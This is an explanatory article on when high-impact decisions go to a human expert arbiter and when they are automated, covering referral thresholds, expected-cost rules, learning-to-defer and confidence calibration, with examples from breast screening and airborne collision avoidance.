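# Human Expert Arbiter or Fully Automated Decision: Time, Cost of Error and Confidence in High-Impact Decisions

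## Two-stage and single-stage decisions: the parts and the choice between them

Organisations automate high-impact decisions in two main ways. In a *two-stage system*, a partly or wholly automated first stage decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful or disputed ones to a human expert, whose decision is final. In a *single-stage system*, software decides every case and no expert reviews the decision before it takes effect, usually because no expert could do so in time. The right choice depends on the time available, the cost of error, and the confidence of the software's output.

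In breast screening, a disputed image can wait days for an experienced reader. In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme's 2024 guidance on image reading requires two people to read every woman's X-ray images. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel can make the definitive decision. The woman should hear the result within two weeks of her appointment. If she needs more tests, the programme's *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025) call for her to be offered an appointment within three weeks of the screen.

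Airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and, when one gets too close, instructs the crew to climb or descend. This instruction, called a *resolution advisory*, comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are at their closest, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives the crew 5 seconds to start responding, and 2.5 seconds if the device strengthens or reverses the instruction. The crew should follow the advisory even when an air traffic controller has just told them the opposite. The controller would be the obvious expert to ask, but may have older altitude data than the device and does not know about the advisory until the crew reports it.

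### The parts

A *channel* is an automated or human source of a decision on a case. It gives an answer (recall this woman or don't) and usually a *confidence*, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the probability that the answer is right. *Conflict* is disagreement between channels on the same case. The *arbiter* is the human expert who receives the doubtful or disputed cases and makes the final decision on them. *Referral* ("deferral" in the machine-learning literature) is passing a case to the arbiter, and the *referral rate* is the share of all cases referred.

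The *time available* is the period from the first stage's output until a decision would come too late. The *arbiter time* is the period from referral to the arbiter's decision, including any wait while the arbiter finishes other cases. A two-stage system works only if the arbiter time fits within the time available.

The *cost of error* is the loss that a wrong decision causes. It may differ between a missed danger and a false alarm. For example, few people would consider a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy equally harmful.

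### The scheme of Dolgikh and Mulesa

*Collaborative Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Dolgikh and Mulesa, 2021) combines these parts in about the simplest way possible. It describes a two-stage system designed with medical diagnosis, aviation and public security in mind.

1. Each channel $C_k$ takes the case $X$ and returns an answer $c_k(X)$ and a confidence $A_k(X)$ between 0 and 1. The answers are yes or no in the version that they work out.
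2. A decision function $D$ combines the answers into one provisional decision.
3. A conflict function $C$ compares the answers. It is zero if they agree and positive if they don't.
4. If there is no conflict, the provisional decision stands. If there is, the case goes to the expert together with the channels' answers, and the expert decides.
5. Insufficient confidence in a channel counts as conflict, even if the answers match.

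In symbols, with $R$ for the final decision, $E$ for the expert's decision and $t_e$ for the arbiter time:

$$R(X) = \begin{cases} D(X) & \text{if } C(X) = 0 \\ E(X, t_e) & \text{if } C(X) > 0 \end{cases}$$

(Readers who go to the paper will find the letters $C$ and $D$ swapped in its numbered steps. The formula above follows its later summary of the logic.)

In the basic version, one first-stage channel is a human practitioner and the other is a program. Dolgikh and Mulesa expect this to stop working well once programs consistently outperform a regular human operator, because the human channel's mistakes will then worsen the system's performance. They propose filling the first stage with several independently trained programs and keeping a person only as arbiter.

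The scheme requires that the program be at least as accurate as a regular human operator, that the expert be more accurate than every first-stage channel (or at least as accurate, in the all-program version), and that the arbiter time, $t_e$, be no longer than the operating environment allows. The time condition can hold for some cases and fail for others. Dolgikh and Mulesa rule out the expert stage wherever, for at least some inputs, $t_e$ reaches or exceeds the minimum time that the situation allows. It's therefore a bit misleading to call a whole field "two-stage" or "single-stage", since there might be time for a referral at the same installation on a quiet afternoon but not at three in the morning.

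Without an expert stage, a fixed rule such as voting combines the channels' answers, which software can do in milliseconds or less. Because the system's decisions can't be appealed, Dolgikh and Mulesa also ask that it have a verified minimum accuracy on a representative set of decisions and a minimum average confidence on trial inputs.

### Four cases

The choice then depends on whether there is time for the expert and whether the confidence $A$ is above a threshold $A_{min}$. The symbols for time in the original table don't match those in the text around it, so the rows here are in words.

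| | Confidence above the threshold | Confidence at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for the arbiter | Two-stage system: the first stage's decision stands | Two-stage system: the expert decides |
| Not enough time | Single-stage system: the automated decision stands | Single-stage system: "special scenario" |

How much time is enough depends on the field. Dolgikh and Mulesa mention days in diagnosis, minutes in operational flight control, and fractions of a second in finance or information security.

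The special scenario exists because no practical system will produce a confident answer in every critical situation. Some situations will be unlike anything in the training data, so somebody has to define in advance what happens when confidence is low and no expert can answer. Dolgikh and Mulesa's example is to "freeze" the situation at a safe level and raise an alarm for immediate expert attention. This kind of *fallback action* only works if a safe level exists. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, but it is harder to find a safe level for two aircraft on converging paths, where, as the FAA warns, a failure to manoeuvre can itself end in a collision.

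The left-hand column deserves a second look, because the same thing happens in both of its rows: the system acts on the automated answer. Time only makes a difference when confidence is low. This is what makes the scheme economical, but it also means that a wrong answer with high confidence goes through whether or not there is an expert in the next room. (Two confident channels that contradict each other have to count as low confidence here, or the table would not agree with the five steps.)

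### What the scheme leaves open

Dolgikh and Mulesa say that a critical decision should depend on the time frame, the cost of a wrong decision, and the confidence of the output. Only time and confidence appear in the table. Cost enters through the threshold set for a high-impact response, but the paper gives no rule for setting it. A single threshold also doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms. The scheme's measure of a channel's error combines both, so a channel that misses cancers can get the same score as one that recalls healthy women.

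Dolgikh and Mulesa treat the arbiter's time as a given. In practice it depends on who is on duty and how many other cases are waiting, which in turn depends on how often the system refers cases to the arbiter. They also say that an advantage of the two-stage system is that it adds no delay, but this is true only of cases on which the channels agree.

Then there is the evidence. The 2021 paper contains no new measurements. Its claim that an expert arbiter can improve diagnostic accuracy by "up to and above 10%" goes back to Dolgikh (2019), in *A Robust Model for Integration of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Primary Care*, and the figure there is the result of a calculation. Take two channels with accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$ and an expert with accuracy $A_3$, and suppose that their errors are independent. The total error is

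$$E_{tot} = (1-A_1)(1-A_2) + \big[A_1(1-A_2) + A_2(1-A_1)\big](1-A_3)$$

The first term covers the cases that both channels get wrong, which go undetected because the channels agree. The expression in square brackets is the probability that exactly one channel is wrong, which is also the referral rate.

For a group of internal conditions that includes rheumatoid arthritis, Dolgikh set the accuracy of the practitioner and the program at 80% each and the expert's at 90%. The practitioner and the program are then both wrong in 4% of cases. They disagree in 32%, and the expert gets a tenth of those wrong, which adds 3.2%. The total error is 7.2%, so accuracy is 92.8%, compared with 80% for the practitioner alone. The same calculation for mammography, with the practitioner and the program at 90% and the expert at 95%, gives 98.1%. The practitioner's figures draw on published rates of diagnostic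 error, with some adjustment for false positives. Dolgikh set the program's accuracy equal to the practitioner's and the expert's 5 or 10 points higher, and did not test the system on patients.

The 92.8% accuracy is higher than the expert would achieve alone, which is suspicious and comes from assuming that the practitioner's and the program's errors are independent. If the two instead tend to get the same hard cases wrong, both might be wrong on 10% of all cases rather than 4%, even though each is still 80% accurate. They would then disagree on only 20% of cases, the expert's mistakes on those cases would add 2 percentage points of error, and overall accuracy would drop to 88%. Sending every case to the expert would be more accurate but much more expensive.

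Dolgikh defends the assumption that the errors of people and programs are not significantly correlated. Fatigue and stress affect people and not programs, and a program usually learns from a wider range of cases than any one practitioner sees. But he grants that rare or novel cases could cause both to err, and he and Mulesa list the point as an assumption in the slides for the 2021 talk. A similar concern appears in the guidance of the NHS Breast Screening Programme, which states that an arbitrator can raise only the specificity of screening (the share of healthy women whom it correctly leaves alone), not its sensitivity (the share of cancers that it finds). If both readers miss a cancer, there is no disagreement to send to the arbitrator.

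*Collaborative intelligent decision systems for safe and reliable AI-assisted medical image diagnostics* (Dolgikh, 2024) is a later restatement for medical images. It adds no measurements but makes a stronger claim, that the system suppresses error "at least to the second power" of a single channel's error. With the 80% channels above, that would mean an error of 4% or less, whereas the 2019 formula gives 7.2%.

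The expert's superiority is an assumption too, though it matters less to the calculated gain than one might expect. Put an arbiter who is no better than the practitioner into the formula, at 80%, and accuracy still comes out at 89.6%. Most of the improvement comes from having a second and third independent opinion. There is some empirical support for this in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of a close relative of the scheme. There a first human and a machine each decide, agreement settles the case, and a second human breaks ties. The procedure asks for another person, not for a better one. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among humans and saved between 28% and 44% of the human decisions. (The baseline is a group vote, so this 10 is not the same 10 as Dolgikh's, who compared his system with a single practitioner.)

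The scheme is less accurate than the program alone when the program is much better than the arbiter. With a program at 98%, a practitioner at 80% and an expert at 90%, the formula gives 97.5%, because the expert overturns more right answers than wrong ones. Dolgikh saw this possibility in 2019 and thought it remote. In the 2021 paper, the argument for the human arbiter already rests partly on trust, which the system can keep only if people retain ultimate control.

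### Arbiter, advised decision-maker, supervisor

Many systems include a person who is not an arbiter. A radiologist who sees a program's suggestion on every image before deciding is an *advised decision-maker*. Because this person handles every case, the arrangement does not reserve expert time for the difficult ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this arrangement with the hybrid confirmation tree and finds that people do not distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice well enough, and that they rely on advice too little overall. When the program was right and the first human disagreed, an independent tie-breaker often sided with the program, but people who received the same correct answer as advice and disagreed with it did not change their minds often enough.

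This is awkward for Dolgikh and Mulesa, because their expert receives the channels' answers along with the disputed case. The expert has an arbiter's authority but works in conditions similar to those of a decision-maker receiving advice. Hiding the answers might help, but it would probably have a drawback too. NHS guidance on breast screening cites evidence that second readers who don't see the first result have higher sensitivity but lower specificity.

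A *supervisor* watches an action that is already under way and may stop or change it. On some aircraft, for example, the autopilot flies the resolution advisory by itself. The FAA wants the crew to monitor the autopilot closely, and to disengage it and fly by hand if it does not comply with the advisory. If a supervisor does nothing, the action continues, whereas if an arbiter does nothing, the case stays undecided until a fallback action takes over. A system with a supervisor can therefore still be single-stage.

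Crews who fly the advisory by hand are a less clear case. They carry out the decision themselves and may decline it only if complying would endanger the flight, or if they have the other aircraft definitely in sight and can ensure separation. Doubt about whether the threat is real is not a valid reason to decline, and the FAA notes that crews may not be able to evaluate this in real time.

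## When referring a case to the expert lowers the expected cost

Dolgikh and Mulesa's scheme has no rule for setting its confidence threshold, but expected cost provides one. Under this rule, a case goes to the arbiter only when the average loss from referring it is lower than the average loss from letting the automated answer stand.

### The comparison for a single case

Let $p$ be the probability that the automated answer to this case is right, and $q$ the probability that the arbiter's answer would be right. A wrong decision costs $L$. A review costs $c$, which is mostly the price of the expert's time. There is also a probability $h$ that the loss $L$ occurs during the wait, for example because a patient gets worse before the specialist has looked at the scan. The expected costs are then

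$$\text{automation: } (1-p)L$$

$$\text{referral: } c + hL + (1-h)(1-q)L$$

The factor $(1-h)$ is there because the arbiter's answer only matters if the harm hasn't already happened. A little algebra shows that referral is cheaper exactly when

$$(1-h)\,q - p > \frac{c}{L}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the case ends well with referral, minus the probability that it ends well without. The right-hand side is the fee as a fraction of the loss. Solving for $p$ gives the missing threshold: the system should refer a case if its confidence is below $(1-h)q - c/L$. (This assumes *calibration*, meaning that answers with 97% confidence turn out right 97% of the time.)

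Take a program with $p = 0.97$, an arbiter with $q = 0.99$, a fee of 50, and a wait that does no harm.

| Loss from an error, $L$ | Cost of automation | Cost of referral | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 94% |
| 2,500 | 75 | 75 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 150 | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,050 | 98.95% |

When an error loses 1,000, the automated decision should stand because the arbiter's fee alone exceeds the expected cost of the program's errors. When an error loses 10,000, referral halves the expected cost. The two options break even at a loss of $c/(q-p) = 2{,}500$. The confidence threshold for referral never exceeds 99%, however large the loss, because above that level the program is more accurate than the arbiter.

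### When waiting does harm

Now suppose that harm strikes at a constant rate of 0.3% a minute. The probability of getting through $t$ minutes unharmed is $e^{-0.003t}$. Putting this in place of $(1-h)$ gives the longest wait for which referral still pays:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{0.003}\,\ln\frac{q}{p + c/L}$$

With a loss $L$ of 10,000, $t^*$ is about 5.1 minutes. As $L$ grows without limit, $c/L$ goes to zero and $t^*$ rises only to about 6.8 minutes, so even a much larger loss doesn't justify a much longer wait.

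The expected cost of referral is $c + hqL + (1-q)L$. The expected loss from waiting, $hqL$, grows in proportion to the stakes, $L$, and so does the benefit from the arbiter's accuracy. Higher stakes therefore make the cost of the expert's time, $c$, relatively small, but they don't change whether a 2-point lead in accuracy outweighs a 2% chance of harm during the wait. High stakes favour the arbiter only if the arbiter is more accurate on the case in question and waiting does little harm.

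The limit is also quite sensitive to the arbiter's lead in accuracy. If the arbiter is right 98% of the time rather than 99%, referral at a loss of 10,000 stops lowering the expected cost after 1.7 minutes, and no loss, however large, justifies a wait of more than about 3.4 minutes. The wait includes the whole arbiter time.

A constant rate of harm is a simplification. For two aircraft on converging paths, $h$ is close to zero while a manoeuvre would still work and close to one after that, so the time available is a hard limit.

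### Misses and false alarms

The calculation so far weights all errors equally. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a criterion that weighs missed failures and false alarms separately. It compares the expected value of assigning a failure-detection task to a human with that of automating it. The comparison uses the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for each option, the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

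Let $r$ be the prior probability of a failure. Let $m_A$ and $f_A$ be the automation's probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, and $m_H$ and $f_H$ the human's. Let $L_M$ and $L_F$ be the costs of a miss and a false alarm, each measured against the right decision. Leaving the fee aside, an expected-value comparison with these inputs favours the human when

$$r\,L_M\,(m_A - m_H) > (1-r)\,L_F\,(f_H - f_A)$$

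When failures are rare, overall accuracy can be a poor guide to who should decide. For example, suppose that 1% of cases are failures. The automation misses 10% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy cases, while the human misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 10%. Because nearly all cases are healthy, the human is wrong about twice as often overall (10% of cases, compared with 5%). The human is still the better choice if a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm.

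Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion assigns a whole task to a human or to automation. A two-stage system chooses case by case, so $r$ becomes the program's estimate of the danger in this particular case, and there are three options:

- Clearing the case costs $rL_M$ on average.
- Raising the alarm costs $(1-r)L_F$.
- Referring the case costs $c + r\,m\,L_M + (1-r)f\,L_F$, where $m$ and $f$ are the arbiter's probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, and the wait does no harm.

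Suppose a miss costs 10,000, a false alarm 1,000 and a review 50, and $m$ and $f$ are both 1%. Referral is then cheapest when the estimated probability of danger is between 0.6% and 86%. The program therefore needs to be 99.4% confident that a case is safe to clear it, but only 86% confident of danger to raise the alarm. If both errors cost 10,000, either decision requires 98.5% confidence, which matches the table above. Unequal costs therefore replace the single threshold in Dolgikh and Mulesa's scheme with two.

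If a false alarm costs less than a review, the system shouldn't refer any cases, since raising the alarm always has a lower expected cost than referring. A delay in breast screening can hurt only the women who have cancer, so the expected harm from waiting is closer to $r\,h\,L_M$ than to $h\,L_M$.

### Chow's reject rule and learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied formal versions of this choice for decades. The classic one is the reject rule that C. K. Chow analysed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A classifier may decline to answer, at a fixed cost. It should decline when the probability of its best answer is below one minus the ratio of that cost to the cost of an error:

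$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

This is the earlier rule, assuming that the arbiter is always right and that waiting does no harm. At a loss of 10,000, the confidence threshold is 99.5%, compared with 98.5% for an arbiter who is right 99% of the time.

Chow's rule has no term for what happens to a case after the classifier declines it. *Learning to defer* fills this gap by sending the case to an actual expert and counting the expert's mistakes. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, trace the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), and describe it as an extension of Chow's line of work. In its standard form, consulting expert $j$ on a case $x$ whose true answer is $y$ costs

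$$c_j(x, y) = \psi(e_j(x), y) + \beta_j$$

where $e_j(x)$ is the expert's answer, $\psi$ is the loss from that answer and $\beta_j$ is the fee. The best possible router (the function that decides who handles each case) picks the expert with the lowest expected cost given $x$. With one free program, one arbiter, and a loss of $L$ for any wrong answer, this means referring the case when

$$q(x) - p(x) > \frac{\beta}{L}$$

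This is the earlier rule again, without harm from waiting, but now both accuracies depend on the case. That dependence is important, because a program's doubt is not in itself a reason to refer. Take two cases with a loss of 1,000 and a fee of 50:

- On a blurred image, the program is right with probability 0.80 and the arbiter with probability 0.82, because nobody can see much in it.
- On a sharp image of an unusual condition, the program is right with probability 0.93 and the arbiter, who has seen the condition before, with probability 0.995.

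Chow's threshold here is 95%, so the system would refer both images, at a total expected cost of 285. Automating both would cost 270. The lowest expected cost, 255, comes from automating the decision on the blurred image and referring the sharp one, even though the program's confidence is higher for the sharp one.

Using the expert's average accuracy in the formula would be a mistake, because cases that are hard for the program may be hard for the expert too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* gives numbers that illustrate this, if we treat the program as the paper's "reference" and the arbiter as the alternative. The program is wrong 20% of the time. The arbiter is wrong on 10% of the cases that the program gets right and on 60% of those that the program gets wrong. The arbiter's overall error is then $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 20\%$, the same as the program's,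 so paying for a review gains nothing. Unlike Dolgikh's accuracy formula, this calculation doesn't require independent errors, but someone has to find out how the arbiter performs on the kind of case that the system would refer.

The arbiter's accuracy can also change over a shift. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, criticises the traditional practice of permanently assigning each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it better, because people get tired and may struggle under time pressure. Designers should instead decide "who does what and when". In the cost rule, $q$ should be the accuracy of the arbiter on duty now, given the time left.

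### Two meanings of "two-stage"

In this literature, "two-stage" often refers to how a system is trained. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call deferral *single-stage* if developers train the predictor and the deferral function together, and *two-stage* if they train only the deferral function, for a predictor that already exists. Both methods can produce a two-stage system in the operational sense. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic program and adds a referral rule uses two-stage training, but its arbiter would have the same job if the developer had trained the program and the rule together.

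In the single-stage method, the model has one output for each possible answer and one for each expert. If it picks an answer, its loss is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. If it picks an expert, its loss is the cost of consulting that expert. A tiny change in the model can flip a decision and make this loss jump, so standard optimisation methods can't minimise it directly. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag proposed one in 2020, but according to Mao and colleagues, later work showed that minimising it may not lead to a model that makes no costly mistakes, even when such a model is available. Mao and colleagues construct surrogates for several experts that are guaranteed to lead to such a model when one is available.

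To learn when to consult an expert, standard two-stage training needs the cost of every expert on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method that queries experts selectively. If some available deferral rule fits the data perfectly, the expected number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, rather than in proportion to it. This would matter a lot for a human arbiter, who can't label a hundred thousand scans to train a program.

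### How the fee changes the referral rate

Two recent experiments raised the cost of consulting an expert and recorded how often a router still consulted one. Both used weather records from Jena, Germany, and added a cost whenever the router used an expert's forecast instead of its own.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) varied the fee for consulting an expert while keeping the data and the four experts the same. The router consulted an expert on every forecast when advice was free, on 75.3% of forecasts at a fee of 0.4, on 39.9% at 1.6, on 13.7% at 3.2, and on none at 6.4. At the highest fee, always consulting cost 8.898 per forecast and never consulting cost 4.183.

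Subtracting the fee of 6.4 from 8.898 leaves about 2.5 for the experts' prediction loss, so the experts reduced the loss by about 1.7 per forecast on average. At a fee of 3.2, nearly double that average reduction, the router still predicted that consulting the experts would reduce the loss by more than the fee on some forecasts. A manager who compared the fee only with the average reduction would have stopped consulting the experts.

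In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) varied the fee for expert advice over a 50-fold range. As the fee rose, the share of forecasts on which their router paid for advice fell from 96% to 0.1%, and its average cost, including fees, rose from 3.711 to 4.174. Since the router bought almost no advice at the highest fee, 4.174 is close to the cost of having no experts. The seven competing methods cost between 4.182 and 5.113 at that fee, which shows that a referral rule that misjudges the value of advice can cost considerably more than no referral.

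These results support the logic of the cost rule, but they aren't evidence about human arbiters. The experts in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* are forecasting programs, and the analysis assumes that buying an answer doesn't affect the outcome, so it doesn't account for situations like a patient getting worse during the wait. The router also learns to correct the expert's answer after buying it, for instance by lowering the forecasts of a model that always runs too warm, which a system can't do if its arbiter has the final say.

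*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) comes closer to human judgment. Its three experts draw their answers from labels that real people gave to small photographs, with some noise added. The router learned to send some images to the experts better suited to them and leave others to the program. This gives some support to the idea that a system can estimate $q(x)$ case by case, although labelling photographs is very different from reading a disputed mammogram.

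### Errors that nobody can price

The main objection to this approach is that some errors can't be priced. Any figure for a preventable death seems arbitrary, and the decision to refer a case then depends on that figure.

The exact value of $L$ matters only if $L$ could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold for referral. In the worked example with a harmless wait, any loss above 2,500 leads to referral, so a hospital needn't decide whether a missed diagnosis costs a hundred thousand or ten million. With a three-minute wait at 0.3% a minute, the threshold rises to about 4,500. If the wait is longer than 6.8 minutes, no value of $L$ would justify referral.

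A harder problem lies in the probabilities.

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) reports that people estimate proportions fairly well unless the probability is close to 0 or 1, and that they tend to treat $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-8}$ as the same. If an error costs a billion, the expected loss is 10,000 at $10^{-5}$ and 10 at $10^{-8}$. With a review fee of 50, confusing the two could reverse the decision to refer the case to an expert.

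The usual alternative to minimising expected cost is to cap the probability of error. The organisation chooses a maximum, say 2%, and the system uses the cheapest option that stays within it. This avoids having to estimate the cost of an error, but someone still has to know whether the probability of error is above or below 2%, so the difficulty with very small probabilities remains.

The comparison below uses the same program and arbiter for both rules and sets harm at 0.3% for each minute of waiting. The cap applies to the total probability of a bad outcome, including harm during the wait.

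| Situation | Lowest expected cost | Cap of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ = 1,000, harmless wait | Automate | Refer |
| $L$ = 10,000, harmless wait | Refer | Refer |
| $L$ = 10,000, four-minute wait | Refer | Neither option qualifies |
| $L$ = 10,000, six-minute wait | Automate | Neither option qualifies |

In the top row, the cap makes the organisation spend 50 on a review that prevents an average loss of 20. With a looser cap of 5%, the organisation accepts the program's answer whatever the stakes, even if a review would save thousands.

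The bottom two rows show that a cap can rule out every option, whereas expected cost always identifies a best one, even if all are bad. Under a 2% cap, the program never qualifies, and referral stops qualifying after about 3.4 minutes. This result can be useful, since designers then know that they need a fallback action or shouldn't run the system in such conditions. But if a decision has to be made anyway, the cap needs a supplementary rule. The natural one is to choose the option with the lower probability of a bad outcome. This rule favors referral for waits of up to 6.8 minutes, the same limit as with an infinitely large $L$, so using a cap instead of assigning a cost to errors doesn't give the arbiter more time.

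An organisation can also apply the cap to the average over all cases, much as Dolgikh and Mulesa do with their minimum accuracy for single-stage systems. Auditors can check an average by counting errors, which they can't do with a single case. But an average cap still puts a price on errors. If every review costs the same and waiting is harmless, the cheapest way to meet the cap is to refer the cases where the arbiter's lead is largest and stop once the average error is low enough. If the last case referred has a lead of 2 percentage points and the fee is 50, the organisation has paid at a rate of 2,500 per error avoided for that case, and an expected-cost rule with $L = 2{,}500$ would have produced the same referrals. If next month's cases are harder, the organisation will have to refer cases with smaller leads to stay under the cap, and the implied price of an error will rise even though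 nobody has decided that errors are worse.

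## How the automated stage measures its own confidence

The rules in the previous section depend on $p$, the probability that the automated answer is right. A program can't observe $p$, so it computes a proxy.

### Where the figure comes from

The most common source of confidence is a *class probability*. A neural network that sorts images into classes gives each class a raw score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest number serves as the confidence. This takes no extra work, but training fits the numbers only to cases like those in the training data.

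Developers can also use agreement as a measure of confidence. They train several networks from different random starting points (an *ensemble*), or draw several answers from one language model, and calculate the share of answers that agree. Ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one. Networks trained on the same images may also agree on the same wrong answer.

Another option is a separate error predictor, a second model trained on past cases to predict when the first one is wrong. It can use the image, the first model's score, or both.

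A user can ask a language model how confident it is in its answer. Many companies don't give users access to their models' internal probabilities, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each model in *ConfidenceBench* state a probability along with its answer. They caution that this number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

### Calibration and how to measure it

To check calibration, researchers group answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

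$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\big|$$

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability of success for each. They then ran the model on the problems for about three weeks. Excluding problems that turned out to be already solved or badly posed, it settled 9 of the remaining 87.

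| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share settled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 points |

The ECE is therefore

$$\frac{42(0.477) + 19(0.568) + 17(0.548) + 8(0.450) + 1(0.900)}{87} \approx 0.513$$

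The list contains only problems the model rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose chances the model overestimated. The gap might be smaller on problems somebody else picked.

A two-stage system needs more than a low ECE. Suppose a program is right on 97% of cases and reports 97% confidence on every one. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to refer. To be useful for that, confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For the conjectures it was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Its probabilities were useless at face value but would still have helped someone decide which problems to try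 first.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In ConfidenceBench, 15 language models each answered 200 four-choice questions three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last, at 0.367.

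Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25%. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that. For example, one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. But no calibrated model can be expected to score above 0.25. Flash-Lite scored well above it, and so did Sol Ultra on the conjectures, at 0.351.

### Acting on the most confident cases

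In *selective prediction*, a system sorts cases by confidence, acts on the top share and declines the rest. The share it acts on is its *coverage*, so in a two-stage system the referral rate is one minus the coverage. Here is an invented validation sample of 1,000 cases with known answers:

| Cases acted on | Lowest confidence among them | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 1 | 0.5% |
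| 500 | 97% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 88% | 24 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 60 | 6.0% |

The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate against the share of cases the system acts on. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be roughly flat at 6%. If every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one, the curve would stay at zero until the system acted on more than 940 cases.

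To set a threshold, the organisation picks a target error rate and finds the largest share of cases it can automate without exceeding that rate. Here, a target of 1% gives a threshold of 97%, and the arbiter gets the other 500 cases. The target applies to the average error rate across all automated cases. Lowering the threshold to 88% would raise that average to only 3%, but the 300 extra cases contain 19 errors, a rate of 6.3%. The cost-based threshold depends on the error rate among those extra cases, not on the average.

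The 1% is also uncertain, because a program with a true error rate of 2.1% would make five or fewer errors in 500 cases about one time in 20. To claim an error rate of 1% or less with 95% assurance, the organisation would need to find no more than five errors in about 1,050 accepted cases. If it tried many thresholds on one sample and kept the one with the best result, that result probably understates the program's error rate, so it should check the chosen threshold on fresh cases.

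### How many cases a claim about rare errors needs

Let $\varepsilon$ be the true error rate. The probability of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 95% assurance that the error rate is below $\varepsilon$, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000, an organisation needs about 30,000 cases with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 47,000 cases, and if it finds two, about 63,000.

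These numbers refer only to cases above the threshold, so a system that acts on half its cases needs a validation sample twice as large. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each accepted case. The cases must be independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Thirty thousand images from one scanner, with several from each patient, provide less evidence than the same number of independent, representative images.

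Only dangerous cases count as evidence about how often a program misses danger. To show that a program misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a hospital needs to test it on about 300 cancers and have it detect them all. If 1 woman in 100 has cancer, the hospital needs screening images from about 30,000 women.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

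1. The developer runs the finished program on $n$ new cases with known answers and chooses a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, say 5%.
2. For each case, the developer records one minus the probability that the program gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer looked implausible to the program.
3. The developer sorts these scores from low to high and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 999 cases and $\alpha$ = 5%, this is the 950th.
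4. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than this cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.92, so every answer with a probability of at least 8% goes into the set. If the program assigns probabilities of 85% to pneumonia, 10% to heart failure and 5% to neither for an X-ray, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. A two-stage system could act when the set has exactly one answer and refer the case to a human expert otherwise.

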